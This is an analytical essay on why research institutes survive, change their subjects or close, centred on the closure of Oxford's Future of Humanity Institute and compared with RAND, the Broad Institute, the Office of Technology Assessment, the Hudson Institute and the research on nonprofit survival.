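In a 2019 document that stayed private, FHI's staff listed things that might destroy the institute and voted on one another's suggestions. Many proposed some version of "administrative headwinds", and specific examples included a hiring freeze. One person also worried that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents where nobody else would read it.

The freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. Staff could sometimes negotiate an exception, but not often enough to replace the people who were leaving. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 for several governments, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor was ready to pay, but the university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside, so the larger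 project never happened.

FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to persuade Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Minow had tried something similar at RAND, but he had the authority to speak for the institute and could back his request with a threat. FHI's staff were Oxford employees, and the institute had to rely on a donor to complain on its behalf.

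FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the program for young researchers, resigned that August. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's ideas but criticized him for delegating badly, communicating too little with his staff and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some friends of the institute, and a copy reached the faculty through someone else. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but estimated that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

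By June 2022, FHI was back to its 2017 staff size. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration, sometimes working 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent in 1996, at the age of 23, in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published it himself with an apology, which some of his colleagues found insensitive. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his staff or do any work for FHI. When the staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, it refused to discuss this because it was a matter for the director, Bostrom. FHI went more than half a year without anyone who could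 negotiate for it. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

The staff considered having Bostrom keep control of research and hand management to a chief executive. They also considered having FHI join one of Oxford's colleges, move to the Faculty of Physics or leave the university. None of these plans succeeded. Staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to Physics, though they had no proof they could show Ough. Many did not want to give up the connection with Oxford.

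In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing, when a university technician came to tell him that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

### Who was to blame?

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. Every former FHI employee who spoke to Ough believed the freezes were meant to choke the institute. Several said relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and thinks FHI could have achieved far more.

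Oxford has said very little about the closure. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated its earlier statement, which begins, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". It acknowledged FHI's contribution to a new field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to carry on the work. Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

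But Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and never found a good way to organize a larger institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an early FHI manager who went on to run CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its offenses were mostly small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, traveled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the faculty kept paying the bill.

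Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and ignored signs that things were going wrong. She said his stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that had to survive in a highly political place.

Nearly all the evidence comes from FHI's side, including the admissions of fault. The magazine that published Ough's article also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. A faculty administrator might describe the same years as a long struggle to get a rich and careless institute to follow ordinary rules. The university employed FHI's staff, so it would have had to answer for an accident on a trip whose risks nobody had assessed.

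The Global Priorities Institute, another young center with large and unusual questions, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. It was less eccentric, and its work looked more like ordinary academic research. So the faculty could tolerate such a center if it behaved like a university department, which counts against the idea that FHI closed because of paperwork alone. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory for research on AI and human flourishing in the Faculty of Philosophy, with none of FHI's staff. A general shortage of administrators therefore seems an incomplete explanation, though a small new laboratory may need far fewer of them.

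Both sides probably made the breakdown worse, but Oxford had the power to end the dispute by closing FHI, and FHI could only leave. The faculty also had little to gain by being patient. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI brought the faculty plenty of money and attention, but also a great deal of work and few of the journal papers it most wanted. A more tactful director might have kept the arrangement going for longer, but it would still have depended on the goodwill of whoever chaired the faculty next.

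Bostrom now wishes that he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. He had been fonder of Oxford in 2018, the year of the large grant. In a poem about FHI, he called the university a "big creaky wheel" but was grateful for its "spaces and hiding places for fragile weeds to bloom".

### Three changes of legal home

A host university gives researchers its name, a payroll office and colleagues in many other fields. FHI's doctoral scholarships attracted students of law, engineering, medicine and zoology because they were already at Oxford. A university also has a library and the license that a British employer needs to sponsor workers from abroad.

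A center could replace its host's administrative services without enormous expense, though credentials and students are much harder to buy. If a center with 40 staff hired four more people at £75,000 each to handle payroll, accounts, legal work and visas, they would cost £300,000 a year, a tenth of the £3 million that the 40 would cost at the same rate. Ten years of these services would have used less than a quarter of FHI's 2018 grant.

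Three institutes have made different trades between these benefits and control.

| Institute | Change | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Left Oxford in 2021 | Power to hire and raise money without the faculty | Oxford's name as employer, its services and easy access to its students |
| Broad Institute | Separated legally from its founding universities in 2009 | Its own board, staff and accounts | A university's administration, but few academic ties |
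| Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences | Joined Stanford in 2008 | A large and permanent host, with its services | Its own board's final authority |

#### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Allan Dafoe had started this group inside FHI in 2017. Sandberg says that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has had great success since. It is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison with FHI, which stayed and did not survive. Both had the same history and host, shared many friends and donors, and faced the same freeze.

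The comparison is still unfair. AI governance was easier to explain to donors and governments than FHI's mixture of population ethics, extraterrestrial life and the physical limits of civilization. The team that left was also young and had less to lose by leaving. FHI's senior researchers had spent more than a decade at Oxford, and several valued the connection for its own sake. The departure probably made things harder for those who remained, because FHI lost its biggest group and could not freely hire another.

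#### The Broad Institute

The Broad Institute, a center for research on genes and disease in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows that a center can separate from a university and remain part of academia. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched it with partners in 2004, and MIT administered it at first. The philanthropists Eli and Edythe Broad gave $100 million to start it, another $100 million soon afterward and $400 million for an endowment in 2008. It became a separate nonprofit in 2009.

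Harvard and MIT stayed closely involved with the Broad Institute. Many of its leading scientists are professors at one of the two universities, and graduate students from both work in its laboratories. The institute cannot award degrees, so it needs the universities for its students, and its senior scientists need them for their professorships. But it can hire engineers, programmers and managers under its own rules, which FHI wanted to do when it tried to expand its COVID-19 forecasts.

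Few centers could copy this easily. At a 5 percent payout, the $400 million gift provides $20 million a year, which covers only a small part of the Broad Institute's costs, so the institute still relies heavily on research grants. The arrangement also needs universities willing to share their professors with an institute they no longer control. Harvard and MIT had helped create the Broad and wanted it to succeed. By the time FHI's staff talked about leaving, their relations with the faculty were so bad that a friendly separation with joint posts was unlikely.

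FHI's best chance to bargain was probably in 2018. The faculty was about to receive the largest donation in its history, and Open Philanthropy could have asked for written terms before it paid. These could have included a deadline for approving jobs, money for extra administrators at the faculty, or a right to move the unspent part of the grant to a new employer. Without such a right, staff who leave a university may have to ask the donor for the money again. Oxford might have refused some of these terms, but FHI would then have learned which ones Oxford would not accept while it still had 40 people and many supporters.

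#### The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences

The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences was a separate nonprofit for more than fifty years before it became part of Stanford University in 2008. The Ford Foundation, which also helped RAND become independent, created the center in 1954 on Stanford's land. It invites psychologists, economists, historians and others to spend about a year there, free from teaching.

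The center gained a host that could handle its administration and was unlikely to run out of money. In exchange, it gave Stanford the power to reorganize or close it, as Oxford did with FHI, and its supporters would have no independent board to stop that.

The center faced a smaller risk than FHI because most of its scholars are visitors with jobs elsewhere, so it does not have to get dozens of unusual researchers through Stanford's appointment panels. A hiring freeze would hurt its staff but would not by itself leave it without scholars, provided that it could still invite fellows. Its visitors also write the kind of books and papers that a university admires. A host's rules do the least damage to a center that needs few employees and does work the host already understands. FHI had come to need many employees and to do work its host did not understand.

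## How long-lived institutes changed their subjects

RAND, the Institute for Advanced Study and the Santa Fe Institute all changed subjects, with mixed success. They have no host university that could stop them from taking up a new subject, but clients can refuse to pay for it and professors can vote against it.

### RAND turns to domestic policy

In 1952 the Ford Foundation enlarged its loan to RAND so that RAND could study computers, social problems and other new subjects, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. But Frank Collbohm wanted the Air Force to be RAND's only client. He put 95 percent of RAND's research effort into military work, according to Time's report on his retirement in 1966.

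Former RAND researchers had meanwhile helped Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, change how the Pentagon made decisions. They used systems analysis, which compares possible courses of action by their costs, benefits and risks. The Air Force had therefore paid to develop a method that its civilian superiors could use to question its requests for aircraft. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson writes in *A Litany of Horrors* that disputes between the Air Force and McNamara forced Collbohm out. The handover may have been less calm than Time suggested when it described an ordinary retirement with a successor ready.

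In July of that year the trustees voted to end RAND's exclusive focus on military research. The new president, Henry Rowen, was a good fit for this change, since he came from the federal Bureau of the Budget and told Time that public policy needed "much better analysis".

Frank Stanton, the chairman of RAND's trustees, wanted it to have more money of its own. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), he could not recall the Air Force ever refusing a study RAND proposed, but he wanted RAND to be able to start one without asking. He pleaded with Pentagon officials to pay a little extra on each job so that RAND could save enough to run for a year without government funding. He thought a group of very bright people was bound to offend the military sooner or later.

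RAND soon found new public and private funders, and by 1972 its methods were central to research on social welfare, according to Grantome's summary of work by the historian David Jardini. But the methods had to change. INFORMS notes that systems analysis in the 1950s and early 1960s often ignored politics, organizations and who would gain or lose, which RAND could hardly do when it advised a city.

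### The New York City-RAND Institute

Mayor John Lindsay asked RAND in late 1967 to help reform New York's city agencies. By the spring of 1969, about forty RAND researchers were working on some thirty studies, though almost none had worked with a city government before. That year RAND and the city set up the New York City-RAND Institute, a nonprofit whose trustees they chose jointly. It spent about $2.5 million a year. A Ford Foundation grant of $900,000 over three years covered about 12 percent, and most of the rest came from the city.

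Peter Szanton, who ran the institute, later wrote a frank account of it in *Not Well Advised*, published by the Russell Sage Foundation. The institute's results varied enormously from one agency to the next.

| City agency | RAND's work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A computer model of Jamaica Bay | The city used it to plan sewage plants |
| Fire | New rules for dispatching and locating fire companies | The department adopted nearly all of it |
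| Housing | A plan to base controlled rents on the cost of upkeep, with aid for poor tenants | The city council passed a similar reform in 1970 |
| Health | More than sixty studies, costing $1.75 million | The health and mental health departments used a few |
| Police | Studies of detectives, patrols and complaints | The commissioner ended the contract, but his successor used the findings |
| Welfare | Forecasts of how many people would need aid | They improved budgeting but had little immediate effect on operations |

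The quality of the research does not explain the pattern. One health study found that New York already had more hospital beds than it needed. Szanton considered the finding correct, but political pressure to build was so strong that the city kept building. The Health Services Administration also replaced its senior officials so often that researchers kept losing the people they worked for. The fire chief, by contrast, helped choose the questions and assigned his own officers to work on them, and RAND's researchers spent much of their time in firehouses and dispatching centers.

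Jan Leendertse, a Dutch-born expert on tides at RAND, thought a computer model of Jamaica Bay could predict how new sewage plants would affect the water. The water commissioner understood the idea but would not pay for anything so speculative, so RAND funded the work itself for a year. The early version convinced the commissioner, and he paid for the rest.

The fire project has a much worse reputation among some critics. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017) attribute many of the 1970s fires in the South Bronx and elsewhere to cuts in fire service that the institute and the federal housing department recommended. The institute cannot have caused the whole problem, because alarms had more than tripled in the five years before its work began to take effect. But a model for managing with fewer fire companies is very useful to a city that wants to save money. Szanton,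 as the institute's former head, also had reasons to judge the project kindly.

The housing work had the largest effects of anything the institute did, and it also made enemies. Lindsay's staff had used RAND's research to prepare for the fight over rents while denying the city council access to it. Szanton wrote in *Systems Problems in the City*, a paper for RAND, that legislators grow suspicious when they see how much knowledge and power research gives the executive. In June 1970, four days after the council passed the rent reform, the city comptroller, Abraham Beame, stopped payment on all consultants' contracts. Beame was a Democrat who had narrowly lost the 1965 election to Lindsay, a Republican.

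The dispute lasted a year, and the comptroller and the council won. RAND kept the main studies going on a smaller scale with its own money and foundation grants, and recovered most of the cost from the city in late 1971. From then on, every contract needed approval from the mayor's opponents. Beame was elected mayor in 1973, the city's finances got worse, and RAND closed the institute in 1975.

RAND went to New York to reduce its dependence on the Air Force, but the institute it created there depended on the city. The city was a less reliable client than the Air Force because the official who ordered the research and the official who paid for it were political enemies.

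### The Health Insurance Experiment

RAND's largest domestic project was already under way when the New York institute closed. In the early 1970s Congress and the public were debating whether the government should provide free health care for everyone. Nobody knew how much more care people would use if it were free, or whether it would make them healthier. A RAND team led by the economist Joseph Newhouse proposed to find out by randomly assigning families to different kinds of insurance.

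*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) describes a study that recruited 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 members, at six sites across the United States. Some families received free care. Others had to pay 25, 50 or 95 percent of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit of $1,000 or a fixed share of their income, whichever was lower. Another group received free care from a health maintenance organization, which provides treatment through its own doctors. Families took part for three to five years, and RAND acted as their insurer, so it saw every claim.

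People who paid 25 percent of their medical bills spent about 20 percent less than those with free care, and those who paid 95 percent spent about 30 percent less. They saved mostly by not going to the doctor in the first place, and they cut back on effective and ineffective treatments about equally. Using less care did most people no measurable harm. But among the poorest and sickest 6 percent, free care led to better results on 4 of the 30 conditions measured, including high blood pressure.

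In *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, the outside economists Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012) reanalyzed the spending data for the roughly 5,800 people not in the health maintenance organization. They found an even larger difference of 39 percent between free care and the 95 percent plan. They warned that sick people may have been more willing to join when offered generous insurance, which would exaggerate the effect. But they wrote that researchers still widely treat the experiment as the "gold standard" on how insurance affects medical spending.

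The experiment cost the federal health department roughly $295 million in 2011 dollars. Some of that presumably paid the families' medical bills, but it was still a very large commitment to an institute that had done almost only military research ten years earlier. The results also influenced insurance plans. Plans that made patients pay a share of their medical bills became much more common in the early 1980s, according to RAND.

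RAND succeeded here with a client much like the Air Force, a large national agency that could pay for years of work on one question. It also succeeded with the Dutch government, which hired it in April 1975 to compare three ways of protecting the Oosterschelde estuary from floods. In June 1976 the Dutch parliament chose a barrier with movable gates, largely because of RAND's study. That project needed detailed computer models of tides, and the Dutch government also adapted Leendertse's model of Jamaica Bay. The year of work that New York's water commissioner had refused to fund probably helped RAND serve the Dutch government, a better client.

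### A computer and a new school in Princeton

In 1945 John von Neumann, a mathematics professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, wanted to build an electronic computer. He had to ask permission because the Institute was committed to theory. The director, Frank Aydelotte, supported him despite opposition from some faculty, according to *IAS Machine (Institute for Advanced Study Computer)*.

According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*, the Institute contributed money, staff and a building for its computer, but the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission paid most of the cost. They had urgent uses for the machine. The historian George Dyson writes in the Institute's *An Artificially Created Universe* that the computer and the race to build a hydrogen bomb sped each other up. The computer was doing calculations by the summer of 1951, and meteorologists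 used it to study the weather.

The Institute's computer ran until 1960, though by the end its main user was Princeton University. Von Neumann had left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in 1957. The most likely reason the Institute built no successor is that no other professor had both the standing and the wish to run an engineering project there. Government contracts had let von Neumann start with little help from the endowment, but they also left the Institute with no permanent funds for computing after he was gone.

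The Institute's machine set the pattern for later computers, according to Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way*. RAND built one of the first copies, named it the JOHNNIAC after von Neumann, and used it for more than ten years. The Institute gave up a field it had helped create. That was a loss, but computer companies were soon spending sums it could not have matched.

Carl Kaysen, an economist who became director in 1966, added social science by creating permanent posts. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took the first post in 1970, and he and Kaysen then proposed the sociologist Robert Bellah for the second. In January 1973 the professors voted against Bellah by 13 to 8, with three abstentions. All the mathematicians opposed him, and several critics said his work was not good enough.

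Kaysen took the nomination to the trustees anyway, and the quarrel reached the newspapers. Bellah withdrew that spring after the death of his daughter. The professors had no formal veto, but they had made the appointment so unpleasant that few outsiders would have wanted it. They did not stop the School of Social Science, which continued after Kaysen left in 1976 and is still one of the Institute's four schools.

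It makes sense that the professors fought so hard, because a permanent appointment is expensive and nobody can reverse it if the work disappoints. A professor who arrives at 40 on $250,000 a year will earn more than $6 million by 65. Von Neumann's project required no such commitment, so his colleagues could tolerate it and then let it lapse. Kaysen's permanent posts were much harder to create, but they kept social science at the institute after he left.

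### Economics at the Santa Fe Institute

The Santa Fe Institute has few permanent staff, so it can change direction with little resistance. Its economics program, which began with money from Citicorp, changed direction twice. *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics* (Fontana 2009) divides the program's history into three phases, each corresponding to a workshop.

At the first workshop, in 1987, the physicists challenged standard economic theory, which assumed that people are well informed and choose the best available option. One of them, Philip Anderson, reportedly asked the economists, "And you guys really believe that?" Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate who had chosen the economists for the workshop, accepted that the theory had gaps, but he wanted to keep it and fill the gaps with ideas from physics and biology.

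The program's first director, W. Brian Arthur, and his colleagues soon built computer models in which many people or firms follow different rules and learn from experience. In his best-known example, people want to go to a bar only if it will not be crowded. Each must guess what the others will guess and do, so no one can decide by logic alone whether to go. By the second workshop, in 1996, Arthur's group saw standard economics as a special case of its own approach.

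Some lines of research faded. Chaos, in which simple rules produce behavior that looks random, had greatly interested the people at the first workshop, and two economists in the program looked for it in financial data. By 1996 the subject had lost much of its importance. The institute had never created a chaos department, so it did not have to close one.

The third workshop, in 2001, returned to a position close to Arrow's. Its organizers, Lawrence Blume and Steven Durlauf, wrote that some of the early hopes "were not met" and that their models did not reject standard economics. Durlauf had also signed the far more rebellious introduction to the 1996 papers. Fontana attributes the reversal mainly to a change in the people and their aims, since the later directors were closer to Arrow.

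Samuel Bowles, who became director in 2000, ended the economics program and replaced it with one in behavioral sciences, which also drew on anthropology, sociology and psychology. Economics had become too conventional for an institute that wanted to work between disciplines. Closing the program was probably easier for Bowles because he went on to lead its replacement. Fontana dates the original program from 1988 to 2004, so the institute's present work in economics is better seen as a successor.

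Fontana thinks the turnover of directors probably kept the program from settling on the approach Arthur's group had developed, which supports Gell-Mann's complaint that research ideas need continuity. But other economists took up the approach elsewhere, and the institute had always meant to start ideas and let others develop them. A donor who wanted the institute to solve a particular problem would have more reason to be disappointed.

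### Closing a department when its director retires

The Max Planck Society, which runs more than eighty research institutes, mostly in Germany, builds each department around a director, who has wide freedom and usually stays until retirement. When a director leaves, the Society decides whether to look for a successor in the same field, give the department a new subject or close it. Outside scientists also review each institute every few years.

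The Society has used this power on whole institutes. In 1970 it founded one in Starnberg, near Munich, for the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who studied the dangers of nuclear war and other threats from modern technology. When he retired in 1980, the Society closed his part of the institute. His co-director, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, resigned the next year. In 2007 the Society turned its history institute in Göttingen into one that studies religious and ethnic diversity.

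This practice avoids arguments about whether a working director's subject is out of date, but it is slow. An institute with five directors who each stay for twenty years faces such a decision only once every four years on average, and a subject that fades in a director's fifth year can last another fifteen. A retirement may also come at a bad time for a subject that is doing well. This arguably happened to Weizsäcker's subject, since fear of nuclear war rose sharply in the early 1980s.

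The Society can close departments because it is large and gets most of its money from the German federal and state governments. It can spend what it saves in one city on a new department in another. An institute with a single director has no other departments, so a decision not to replace the director would close the institute.

### What the successful changes needed

RAND could develop the Jamaica Bay model because it had money that no client controlled. It also used such money to continue its New York studies while the city refused to pay. Neither use required a large sum. An institute that has to ask a funder before every new project will mostly get approval for subjects the funder already understands.

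A trial is also much more useful if the institute can stop it without losing much. RAND risked a year of work on Leendertse's idea, and the Santa Fe Institute held a ten-day workshop on economics before it hired anyone. The Institute for Advanced Study could have tested social science with visitors alone for several years before offering anyone a permanent post. That might have avoided the fight over Bellah, though the best candidates might not have come on those terms.

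Reviews by people outside a project can catch bad ideas, but their value depends on what the reviewers stand to lose. New York's water commissioner was a good judge of Leendertse's model because he was an experienced engineer and needed it to work. The mathematicians who voted on Bellah were judging a field far from their own and may also have worried about their share of the budget, though they could still have been right about his work. An institute would learn more from outside sociologists, who could judge the work without sharing a budget with its author.

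The hardest part of changing subjects is ending old ones, because the people who know a subject best usually depend on it. RAND avoided this problem by adding domestic research while keeping its research program for the Air Force, its original client. It still runs that program. This approach kept many of its best people, but it required new funding. An institute with flat income can take up a new subject only by doing less of something else.

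### Does breadth help an institute survive?

RAND is the best example for the view that institutes last longer when they study many subjects, because when one subject goes out of fashion, another may be attracting money. By its own account, RAND has worked since the 1970s on terrorism, asbestos lawsuits, the ozone layer, prison education and gun policy.

But institutes also become broad because they survive. RAND worked almost entirely on military problems for its first eighteen years, so breadth cannot explain how it survived that period. The Institute for Advanced Study is older than RAND and covers far fewer subjects, and its endowment protects it better than a wider range of research would.

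RAND has changed its subjects much more than its main source of money, which is still the federal government. An institute that studies a narrow range of subjects but has ten unrelated funders could be safer than a broader one that depends on a single government.

Whether breadth dilutes an institute's mission depends on what the mission was. RAND's founding documents committed it to the public welfare as well as the security of the United States, so the Health Insurance Experiment was within its purpose. But someone who had supported RAND because it might help prevent a nuclear war would have seen the experiment as a dilution. RAND kept working on nuclear strategy, but its leaders now had many other subjects to think about.

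RAND could manage this partly because it was large. It had almost 1,200 employees in 1966, so it could send forty researchers to New York and still have plenty of people working for the Air Force. An institute with a staff of forty and eight subjects would have five people on each, and losing two or three of them could end work on that subject.

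## Institutes that closed or shrank, and what survival studies find

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied subjects ranging from health care to missile defense, but it had only one source of money and closed in 1995 when that funding ended. Such cases and statistics on thousands of less famous organizations help correct the survivorship bias in lessons drawn from RAND and its peers.

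### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members had to rely largely on government agencies to judge the new technologies those agencies wanted to fund. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985 it could employ up to 143 people, and it also hired many contractors.

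Congress tried to keep its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) out of party politics. By law, its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the two houses took turns supplying the chair. OTA's reports described options without recommending one. But OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if its director consulted the board first, and it had no way to find clients outside Congress.

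OTA drew complaints early on, and in 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that handled its budget, passed on accusations that its studies were mediocre and mostly sat unused in a warehouse. Other critics said it duplicated work done elsewhere or finished too late. A full report could take 18 months or more, which is most of a representative's two-year term. In the 1980s, OTA's doubts about President Reagan's planned missile shield convinced some conservatives that the office was biased. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, thought OTA had simply seen that the shield would not work as promised.

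Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 after promising a smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), said that other agencies could do the same work, though he admitted that "OTA has done a good job". Some Republicans wanted to save part of it. Henry Hyde supported a plan to cut 50 of its 190 jobs, reduce its budget from $22 million to $15 million and move what was left to the Congressional Research Service, which answers lawmakers' questions. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed. OTA closed on September 29, 1995, according to its own publication, *The OTA Legacy*. Congress gave it $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown, about two months of its last full budget.

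OTA's balanced board gave it little protection. The House never formally appointed its six members that year, so OTA had only half a board when it most needed support. Even Packard praised OTA's staff, but good work did not save it either. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the critics' arguments closely resembled those made before OTA existed.

RAND also began with one government sponsor and a broad research program, but it lasted. The main difference is that RAND was a separate corporation. Its trustees could threaten to close it, an option OTA's director did not have, and they could look for other clients, as they did after 1966. The Air Force also needed RAND's help with decisions it had to make anyway, while many members of Congress could do without OTA's reports.

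Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so in 2020 the office still legally existed, with all its powers but no money. The House voted in 2019 to give it $6 million, but the final budget left this out. By then GAO, Congress's auditing agency, had taken over some of the work. It published its first technology assessment in 2002 and 15 more by 2019, when it planned to increase its science and technology analysts from 49 to 140, almost exactly the number of employees OTA was allowed. Technology assessment for Congress therefore resumed after seven years, in an agency that has many other jobs and is much harder to abolish.

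### The Hudson Institute after Herman Kahn

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, became famous in 1960 for a book arguing that people should plan for nuclear war as they plan for other wars. He left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, to study defense and predict future trends. He ran it until he died suddenly in July 1983, aged 61.

Hudson's trustees decided its future depended on moving to "a community more supportive of the organization and its mission", according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Hudson Institute*. Business and political leaders in Indianapolis wanted a research institute and made Hudson an offer. The Lilly Endowment, a large foundation in the city, promised $1.5 million over three years, and the state of Indiana paid $100,000 toward the move. Hudson arrived in 1984 with a new president, Thomas Bell, who had held senior posts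 in business and government. It worked from a university campus for two years, then moved its staff of more than 50 into a mansion.

The grant came to $500,000 a year, or less than $10,000 for each of those 50 people, so Hudson must have found most of its budget elsewhere. The money probably mattered more as a sign of confidence, and because it gave the new president three years to find clients and donors. Hudson's trustees were probably worried about its survival, since trustees rarely move an institute 600 miles if they think it is safe, but how close it had come to closing is unclear.

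Hudson replaced its founder with a wider range of researchers and studied more subjects, including schools, health care, food policy and the economies of former Soviet bloc countries. It still made forecasts, and its own *History and Values* singles out *Workforce 2000*, a 1987 study of how American jobs would change, as accurate. In 2004 the trustees moved Hudson again, to Washington, to concentrate on foreign policy and national security. According to the institute, its chairman said it was "indebted" to Indianapolis and particularly to the Lilly Endowment.

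Hudson survived its founder's death by changing its city, its leader and many of its subjects. It could do so because its trustees had the authority to accept an offer while the institute still had a national reputation to bring to a new city, and because it needed no host's permission to leave New York. FHI had no board and could not leave Oxford without permission when the university froze its hiring and fundraising. The Indianapolis donors kept Hudson for only twenty years, however, and some of the people who regretted its departure founded the Sagamore Institute to replace it.

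### The National Academies in 2025

Packard had named the National Academy of Sciences as one of the bodies that could replace OTA. The Academy is a private nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1863. With its sister academies of engineering and medicine, it runs hundreds of committees that advise the government. Its operating arm, the National Research Council, lost more than 50 federal contracts in 2025 and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026).

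The council's spending on its own work, including committees and staff, fell by 14 percent. Its total spending fell by only 8 percent, from $205 million to $189 million, because the total includes money the council passes on to others, such as fellowships, which rose by 12 percent. A spokesperson warned against using these figures to measure canceled awards, since spending in one year often comes from grants made earlier.

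The Academies nevertheless ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million. They froze hiring, raised more in donations and collected almost four times as much in membership dues as the year before. They were healthy by the usual financial tests, although the council had lost a sixth of its staff. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of the Academies' committees, said that staff shortages had affected even projects funded mostly by philanthropy. Such projects may still depend on staff whose salaries come from government contracts.

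Schekman also said that the leadership had tried to keep a low profile to avoid angering the Trump administration, but that this had not limited the administration's attacks on science. In 2026 President Trump and other Republicans proposed ending federal funding for the Academies, alleging conflicts of interest on climate panels. The Academies then hired a lobbying firm led by a former Republican senator.

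### How often organizations close

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than old ones. Their staff have to learn unfamiliar jobs and work with strangers, and the organizations must win customers or donors who already trust other organizations. Researchers call this the liability of newness, and later studies of nonprofits have mostly supported it.

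One of the largest is Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019), in *How Do Nonprofits Fail?*, which followed 272,729 American charities between 2005 and 2015. The researchers counted a charity as dissolved if it stopped filing tax returns for three years and permanently lost its tax exemption. By this test 9,663 of them, or 3.5 percent, dissolved. To find out which features went with closure, they used a Cox model, which estimates each charity's risk of closing in a given year if it has survived until then:

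risk = baseline risk × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are features such as age, size and sources of income, and the b's measure how strongly each raises or lowers the risk. The method suits the problem because it can use the years a charity has survived without knowing when it will close, and most of the charities were still open in 2015.

Charities that were younger, smaller or more indebted were more likely to dissolve. Those that earned over half their income from fees had a risk 6.24 percent lower than the others. This difference is small in practice, because only about 70 of every 10,000 charities in the sample dissolved in a typical year, and 6.24 percent of that is about four closures. Charities with several kinds of income also survived better.

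More surprisingly, charities with a larger share of investment income were more likely to close. Lu and colleagues suggest that these charities may have felt less need to control their costs. Another possible reason is that some had stopped raising money because they were already closing, and had little income left except interest. The researchers warn that their results show correlation, not causation.

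Estimates of how often charities close depend heavily on how closure is defined. An earlier study of American charities, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that an average of 2.14 percent closed each year between 1989 and 2000, about three times the rate Lu and colleagues found. If that rate stayed constant, about a third of charities would last 50 years and almost a fifth would last 78 years, RAND's age as an independent nonprofit, so RAND's survival is less remarkable than its fame makes it seem.

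By the end of 2026, the six early AI-risk centers had existed for a combined total of about 91 years, and one of them, FHI, had closed. The same arithmetic gives a closure rate of 1.1 percent a year, in line with ordinary charities. But with only one closure, the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 6 percent, and the six are themselves survivors of an unknown number of attempts to start such centers.

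Large studies of charities also miss much of what happened to these centers. The studies rely on tax returns, and a center inside a university does not file its own, so FHI's closure would not appear in them. Hudson and the National Academies would count simply as survivors. Most of the charities studied also get most of their income from fees, while AI-risk centers sell very little.

#### Research centers that lost their main grant

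A much smaller study, *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010), is a closer match. It covers all 33 university engineering research centers that had reached the end of their National Science Foundation (NSF) funding, which lasts ten or eleven years. NSF had typically supplied between a third and a half of their money.

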